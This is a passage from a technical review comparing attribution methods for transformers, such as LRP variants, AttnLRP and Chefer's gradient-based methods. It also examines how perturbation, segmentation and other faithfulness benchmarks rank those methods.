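The attention rules matter more in language models. Replacing only CP-LRP's attention rules with AttnLRP's raised the IMDB score from 1.72 to 2.09 and the Wikipedia score from 7.85 to 9.49, which is still below GAE. The rest of the gain came from applying the equal split to LLaMA's feed-forward layers, which multiply two activations. Ali et al. had not discussed such layers, so Achtibat and colleagues had to choose a CP-LRP rule for them and treated one factor as a constant. Part of AttnLRP's lead is therefore over their extension of CP-LRP,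 not the published method.

A separate test on SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages, checked whether the highest-scoring token fell inside the correct answer. With Mixtral 8x7b, a model that routes each token to a few specialised subnetworks, it did so 91 per cent of the time for GAE, 50 per cent for CP-LRP and 96 per cent for AttnLRP. With Flan-T5-XL, GAE and AttnLRP tied at 94 per cent. GAE's maps overlapped less with the full answer because they also highlighted irrelevant text. The test measures plausibility, since a model can use words outside the marked answer.

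Achtibat and colleagues left the CVPR method out of all of these results because it was numerically unstable in preliminary experiments, for which they give no scores. Their table credits one row to the CVPR paper, with 0.27 on ImageNet, but that row is Chefer's adaptation of Grad-CAM, an older method. The adaptation weights only the last attention map by its gradient. The comparison therefore measures GAE's performance but not how faithful the CVPR method is on the models where it runs stably.

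### Grouping and leave-one-out

The equal split also has a weakness, which is that its scores depend on how the calculation is written. You et al. take the function $x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 receives half of the relevance and the other two inputs share the rest, giving 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the scores are 12, 6 and 6. The function and its gradients are the same in both cases, so the equal split violates implementation invariance.

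You and colleagues then trained a small attention network to recognise handwritten digits. It had no softmax, so the product of queries, keys and values could be grouped in two ways. The two versions shared the same weights and computed the same function, but AttnLRP's scores for them had a correlation of 0.79. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax sits between the two products and prevents this regrouping, so the experiment does not measure how large the problem is in practice. AttnLRP's own formula for several factors can also resolve the arithmetic example, since treating all three factors as one product gives each of them 8. You and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for attention, propagating relevance through larger blocks at once.

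The same arithmetic applies to the CVPR method's relevance pass, because its normalisation also halves relevance at each product. GAE is unaffected.

In their other experiment, You and colleagues compared attribution scores with leave-one-out, the change in a model's output when one part of the input is removed. For each sentence, they masked one token at a time in BERT's input and correlated the changes in output with the attribution scores.

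| Method | SST, correlation | IMDB, correlation | SST, perturbation | IMDB, perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

On the short sentences of SST, CP-LRP matches leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP does. On the longer IMDB reviews the two are nearly equal, possibly because long texts contain more words that carry the same information. The perturbation columns give the area between removal curves, as in the AttnLRP paper. On this measure, AttnLRP is slightly ahead on SST and CP-LRP is ahead on IMDB, whereas AttnLRP was ahead on IMDB with LLaMA. The ranking of the two methods evidently depends on the model as well as the test.

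The single-head example suggests why ignoring the softmax can help. Masking the first token lowers the output by 1.76, and masking the second raises it by 0.24. CP-LRP's scores of 0.881 and −0.119 have the same ratio as these changes, while AttnLRP gives the second token a score close to zero. The match is exact only because the two values are opposites, but the example shows how crediting a token for attracting attention can hide its effect on the output.

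You et al. blame AttnLRP's linear approximation of the softmax. When several match scores are large and similar, the gradient is accurate for small changes but may give a very wrong estimate of the effect of removing a token. Replacing AttnLRP's attention rules with CP-LRP's one layer at a time helped most in the middle and later layers, with peaks around layers 6 and 10 of BERT's 12 on SST. The swap removes both the softmax rule and the equal split between weights and values, so the test cannot show that the softmax rule causes all of the error. The study covers only one full-size transformer and neither of Chefer's methods.

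### Chefer's return to LRP

Hila Chefer co-wrote *Revisiting LRP* (2025) with Yarden Bakish, Itamar Zimerman and Lior Wolf. The paper is the closest thing to a later statement of Chefer's view. GAE had dropped LRP as unnecessary, but *Revisiting LRP* calls LRP-based methods the state of the art and builds on AttnLRP. It describes the CVPR method as a hybrid of LRP and attention maps that was a breakthrough in its time, but does not respond to the criticism about instability.

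The paper criticizes earlier LRP methods for transformers because they ignored position. Transformers need extra information about the order of their tokens, and many models provide it by adding a position vector to each token's embedding. For these models, the paper splits relevance between the embedding and the position vector in proportion to their values. Other models, including LLaMA, rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. For those, the new rule assigns the rotation half of the relevance that reaches the rotated queries and keys, and collects this share separately in every layer.

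In three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer, position accounted for between 9 and 22 per cent of the total relevance. The paper also constructs a small attention model whose output depends only on position, and proves that existing rules give every token in it a score of zero. Zero is defensible as a measure of how much each token's content mattered, but the example shows that a relevance map made with these rules can miss everything the model used.

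The measured gains over AttnLRP are mostly modest. On IMDB with LLaMA 2-7B, the area under the curve as tokens were added back in order of relevance rose from 0.779 to 0.796. On multiple-choice questions with LLaMA 3-8B, it rose from 0.365 to 0.377. DeiT scores for the predicted class improved by 3.97 points on average when the least relevant parts of images were removed first, but AttnLRP did better in half of the cases when the most relevant parts were removed first.

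Position may not explain all of the improvement. The method sums only positive contributions across layers, a strategy that the paper traces partly to Chefer's earlier work. Without this aggregation, the IMDB result falls to 0.759, below AttnLRP's. Discarding negative contributions also means that the final scores need not sum to the output, even though the paper proves that its propagation rules conserve relevance. Chefer's later method therefore adopts LRP's rules but keeps a feature that Achtibat and colleagues criticised in GAE.

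### Simpler code and incomplete versions

Arras and colleagues note that implementations with the same name can differ, which complicates comparisons between these methods. Early LRP code lacked the rule for activation functions in the MLP blocks, and by their account a complete implementation first appeared in 2023. A poor score for "LRP" in an older comparison may therefore be due to missing rules.

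Their own benchmark uses subject-verb agreement in real sentences. BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3 choose between two verb forms, and each attribution method explains the difference between the two scores. Relevance should fall on the verb's subject, so the correct answer is known without removing any words. The comparison covers LRP, AttnLRP, two gradient methods and ALTI-Logit, which traces contributions back through attention but not through the MLP blocks. It leaves out both of Chefer's methods. One stated reason for omitting the CVPR method is numerical instability, but the evidence cited is the AttnLRP paper, so this is not an independent finding.

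Arras and colleagues also show how to compute AttnLRP as Gradient × Input with a few changes to the backward pass. The original code replaced the backward function of every layer, which made it slower and harder to adapt. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a similar formulation to forecasting models. It averages the size of each input's relevance over many samples to estimate how strongly the forecast depends on that input.

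*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) goes further with DynamicLRP, which works on the graph of elementary operations that software already records to calculate gradients. It moves backward through this graph from the output. When an operation lacks a value needed to divide relevance, DynamicLRP stores the unfinished step as a "promise" and completes it once the value is available. This is meant to remove the need for custom layers, which was one reason Chefer and colleagues had dropped LRP.

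## Tests of faithfulness: what they measure and how Chefer's methods score

CP-LRP beat GAE on every dataset in Ali et al., but GAE beat CP-LRP on two of the three tasks in the AttnLRP paper. Such reversals are common because nobody knows the correct attribution for a real model, so researchers rely on indirect tests that each measure something slightly different. Chefer's methods do much better on some of these tests than on others.

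### The CVPR paper's own tests

Chefer and colleagues point out that explainability has no agreed definition. It isn't clear, for example, whether a map should cover a whole object or only the few places that determined the label. They avoided the question and set out to improve "performance on the acceptable benchmarks of the field", of which they chose three.

For the perturbation test, Chefer and colleagues masked pixels in the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and measured a ViT's accuracy as the masked share grew from 10 to 90 per cent. Positive perturbation masks the highest-scoring pixels first, and negative perturbation masks the lowest-scoring first. The result is the area under the accuracy curve. The segmentation test treats each relevance map as a guess at the object's outline and compares it with human annotations of 4,276 ImageNet images. The third test uses film reviews in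 which people marked the passages that justify the verdict. Chefer and colleagues measured how much BERT's 10 to 80 highest-scoring tokens in each of 200 test reviews overlapped with those passages.

| Test | Rollout | Partial LRP | CVPR method | Lead over rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive perturbation (lower is better) | 20.05 | 19.64 | 17.03 | 3.02 |
| Negative perturbation (higher is better) | 53.10 | 50.49 | 54.16 | 1.06 |
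| Segmentation, pixel accuracy | 73.54 | 76.31 | 79.70 | 6.16 |
| Segmentation, mIoU | 55.42 | 57.94 | 61.95 | 6.53 |
| Segmentation, mAP | 84.76 | 84.67 | 86.03 | 1.27 |

Partial LRP takes relevance only from the attention layer nearest the output and ignores earlier layers. The CVPR method has the best score in every row. It also beats all the baselines on the film reviews, for which the paper shows results only in a graph.

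The size of the lead depends on the test. Rollout is only about one point behind on negative perturbation, although it ignores the class. The lead also varies between segmentation measures. It is more than 6 points on pixel accuracy and mIoU (mean intersection over union, a measure of overlap), which need a cut-off to divide the map into object and background. It is only 1.27 points on mAP (mean average precision), which uses the map's graded scores. Part of the larger lead may therefore come from how well the cut-off suited each map.

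Chefer and colleagues also tested reduced versions of the method. A version using only the attention layer nearest the output scored 18.01 on positive perturbation and 52.43 on negative perturbation, where it did slightly worse than rollout. Multiplying across layers therefore helped on this ViT, but most of the advantage on positive perturbation came from combining relevance with gradients in a single layer.

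### Objections to the tests

An image with half of its pixels masked is unlike anything in the training data. If accuracy falls, the cause may be the missing information or the unfamiliar input, and the perturbation curve doesn't show which. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a picture of a linnet. Masking the top 30 per cent of pixels lowered the ViT's confidence by more than 0.9, whether the pixels were ranked by the CVPR method, raw attention or random numbers. Across whole datasets, random scores did about as well as the CVPR method on the usual perturbation metrics, and sometimes better. A likely reason is that random masking damages every patch a little, while masking by a smooth map removes one region and leaves the others intact.

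In *HiLRP*, Nishankar and colleagues report that modern vision transformers often keep their prediction even when an important region is removed, which leaves tests that remove regions with little to measure.

One remedy is to train the model on masked images. ROAR, a 2019 protocol by Hooker and colleagues, retrains the model after each round of removal, but this produces a different model for every attribution method. The outline of the mask can also reveal the class. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) avoids both problems. It fine-tunes one model for all methods and deletes one of 16 patches at random from half of the training images, so the mask contains no information about the class. The test then deletes one patch at a time and correlates the drop in the class score with the patch's total attribution.

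On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, Grad-CAM ranked first without this fine-tuning, and a version of Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, ranked first with it. The two full rankings still had a correlation of 0.89, so unfamiliar inputs distorted the single-patch test but did not make it useless. However, the fine-tuned model is not quite the model that people wanted to explain, and the test does not measure the effect of patches that matter only in combination.

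Results can also change with the fill value. A black square hides little in a photograph of the night sky but adds a new shape to a snowy scene. Hesse and colleagues repeated their test with zeros, random values and blur, fine-tuning the model for each. The ranking with zeros correlated at 0.99 with the ranking for random values and at 0.96 with the one for blur. The fill value therefore matters much less after fine-tuning, but most published tests don't fine-tune the model.

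The order of removal can matter even more. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Integrated Gradients ranked best of ten methods when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first, but worst when the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first. A paper that reports only one order can therefore make a method look much better or worse than the other order would.

Tests based on segmentation and human rationales have a different weakness because they measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water and scores badly. The film reviews have the same problem. In Ali et al., some names pushed DistilBERT towards a positive rating, but few people would mark a name as a reason to like a film. Eshghi and colleagues note more generally that a sharp map can be unfaithful and a faithful one can expose an unwanted shortcut.

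A map that ignores the image can still get a high localisation score. The Pointing Game checks whether a map's highest-scoring pixel lies inside the object, and Nishankar and colleagues found that a fixed blob in the centre gets near-perfect results when the objects are large and centred. Segmentation is still a reasonable test for someone who wants to locate objects, and images with several objects can show whether a map responds to the chosen class, but a map can pass both tests without being faithful.

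Localisation results also depend on the cut-off. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, scale each map from 0 to 1 and count everything above 0.5 as object. On ImageNet, rollout then scores 0.36 on intersection over union and the CVPR method 0.20. This reverses the CVPR paper's ranking, though the two papers use different annotations. The CVPR method's precision was 0.91 and its recall 0.22, so nearly all the pixels it kept were on the object, but they covered little of it. Such a map outlines the object poorly but could still explain the prediction well if those few pixels determined the label.

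Finally, perturbation scores are hard to compare across models. Suppose one model outputs 1 if all ten parts of an input are present, another outputs 1 if at least one part is present, and both otherwise output 0. The parts are interchangeable, so every order of removal is equally good, but the average drop in output over the ten steps is 1 for the first model and 0.1 for the second. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) demonstrates this problem with toy models and proposes rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values that the model allows. This keeps comparisons within one model intact, but finding the limits takes a lot of computation. The CVPR paper's image comparisons all use a single ViT, so the problem doesn't affect their rankings.

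### The area between the two curves

A common repair combines both orders of removal. Su and Luo subtract the area under the curve for most important first from the area for least important first:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{least first}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{most first}}$$

The AttnLRP paper uses the same idea. For random scores the two orders are equivalent, so the difference is zero on average. If a model loses accuracy under any kind of masking, both curves fall and much of the effect cancels in the difference. The formula gives 37.1 for the CVPR method and 33.1 for rollout when applied to the CVPR paper's numbers.

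Su and Luo replaced all 196 patches of each image with zeros, one by one. Their comparison includes AG-CAM, which weights attention by class gradients, and their own method, BiCAM, which also keeps negative contributions.

| Method | ImageNet | VOC, at least two classes | COCO, at least two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.269 | 0.148 | 0.181 |
| CVPR method | 0.340 | 0.403 | 0.398 |
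| AG-CAM | 0.369 | 0.427 | 0.414 |
| BiCAM | 0.382 | 0.463 | 0.441 |

In these 2026 results, the CVPR method does much better than rollout but worse than two newer methods that also use gradients. Its lead over rollout is much larger on images with several classes, where rollout is at a serious disadvantage because it produces the same map for every class.

The subtraction doesn't make the masked images any more familiar to the model, and the effects of their unfamiliarity may not cancel, because one order may remove a compact object while the other removes scattered background. The problems of choosing a fill value and of model-dependent limits also remain. With a single number, readers can also miss which order produced the advantage. On ImageNet, AG-CAM scores slightly better than BiCAM when the most important patches are removed first (0.161 against 0.165, where lower is better), and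 BiCAM leads overall only because of its result in the other order.

### Independent evaluations

Su and Luo tested their own method against its rivals. The next four evaluations come from papers that propose a test or benchmark rather than an attribution method, so their authors had less reason to favour any one method.

Wu and colleagues tested both of Chefer's methods on ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B. Their metric, the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient (SaCo), sorts pixels by score into equal groups and masks each group separately. For every pair of groups, masking the higher-scoring one should cause the larger drop in the model's confidence. If it does, SaCo adds the difference between the two groups' scores; if not, SaCo subtracts it. Dividing the total by the sum of all the differences gives a result between −1 and 1.

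For example, suppose three groups have scores of 6, 3 and 1 and cause drops of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group passes both of its comparisons, which adds 3 and 5. The second fails against the third, which subtracts 2. The result is 6/10, or 0.6.

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAE | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| CVPR method | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| ATTCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
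| Attention rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| CP-LRP | 0.054 | 0.016 | −0.020 |

GAE ranked first of ten methods on ImageNet at every group size. The CVPR method ranked second with 5 or 10 groups and third with 20, behind ATTCAT, another method that combines attention with gradients. Achtibat and colleagues had excluded the CVPR method as numerically unstable, but the instability apparently doesn't ruin its results on ordinary image classifiers.

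SaCo has its own bias because it uses the size of the scores. If the three scores in the example were 36, 9 and 1, their order would be the same but the result would rise from 0.6 to 0.77. A map that exaggerates its largest scores can therefore get a better result when those scores are in the right place. Achtibat and colleagues had criticised the CVPR method for this kind of exaggeration.

*FunnyBirds* (2023) tested the CVPR method on artificial images of birds, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. The benchmark can remove any part cleanly, and the training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble ones the model was trained on. On a ViT-B/16, the CVPR method scored highest overall, at 0.86, compared with 0.82 for Integrated Gradients and 0.52 for rollout.

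Much of the CVPR method's lead over rollout comes from contrastivity, which measures whether maps for different classes highlight different parts. The overall score averages this with completeness and correctness. Rollout produces the same map for every class, so it gets 0 for contrastivity, while the CVPR method gets 0.95. On correctness, which compares each part's score with the effect of removing it, rollout is slightly ahead at 0.76 to 0.74. Retraining the ViT changed the correctness score of Integrated Gradients by 0.03, so a difference of 0.02 means little. RISE, which estimates importance by masking the image many times, scored higher than both at 0.79. The CVPR method is evidently good at finding the parts that matter for a class, but no better than rollout at ranking them.

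Hesse and colleagues used Chefer's released code for their test on real photographs. On a fine-tuned ViT-B/16, the CVPR method tied for first place with a version of Integrated Gradients, while rollout ranked in the middle. But scores were generally low. Attribution methods scored worse on this ViT than on ResNet-50, where the best method for explaining a standard network reached a correlation of only 0.255.

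*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, the broadest evaluation. It ranks 17 methods on 11 faithfulness metrics, using everyday photographs, retina scans and satellite pictures. The CVPR method's median rank on images was 6, compared with 8 for rollout, but its individual ranks ranged from first to last. It came first on three metrics that remove pixels or regions in order of score, the kind of test Chefer and colleagues designed it for. It came 16th on faithfulness correlation, which masks random sets of pixels and compares their total scores with the change in output.

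That 16th place is weak evidence against the method. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar and colleagues found that faithfulness correlation barely separates attribution methods. The CVPR method's rank also varied widely with the type of data, from a median of 3 of 17 on three-dimensional medical scans to 13 of 14 on point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space. Klein and colleagues found that metrics disagreed unusually strongly about all three attention-based methods, and they warn that the choice of metric is especially risky for these methods.

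### Why the rankings disagree

Some comparisons do not use the same models for every method. In LATEC, general methods such as Grad-CAM ran on two convolutional networks and a transformer, while the CVPR method ran only on the transformer. Klein and colleagues standardise the scores before combining them, but the final ranks still partly reflect differences between models.

The gap between two methods can depend heavily on the test. CP-LRP and GAE scored almost the same on ViT-B-16 in the AttnLRP paper but very differently on SaCo. The AttnLRP paper removed pixels cumulatively and replaced them with zeros. For SaCo, Wu and colleagues masked one group of pixels at a time, replaced it with the image's mean value and averaged the results over three models. Different implementations of CP-LRP may also have contributed to the discrepancy.

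Shared code is another problem, because studies that look independent can repeat the same choice. *FunnyBirds* and Wu and colleagues both use the CVPR paper's adaptation of Grad-CAM, so that adaptation's weak results in all three papers are not three separate findings about Grad-CAM.

Tuning can also favour newer methods. Su and Luo chose BiCAM's number of layers and its temperature, which controls how concentrated the attention is, by comparing results on VOC, one of the datasets in their main tables. At the chosen temperature of 2, BiCAM's intersection over union on VOC was 0.370. It fell to 0.206 at a temperature of 3 and to 0.105 at 1, which is below the CVPR method's 0.168. The CVPR method has no comparable settings. BiCAM's advantage over it on the area between the curves was more stable and held at all three temperatures.
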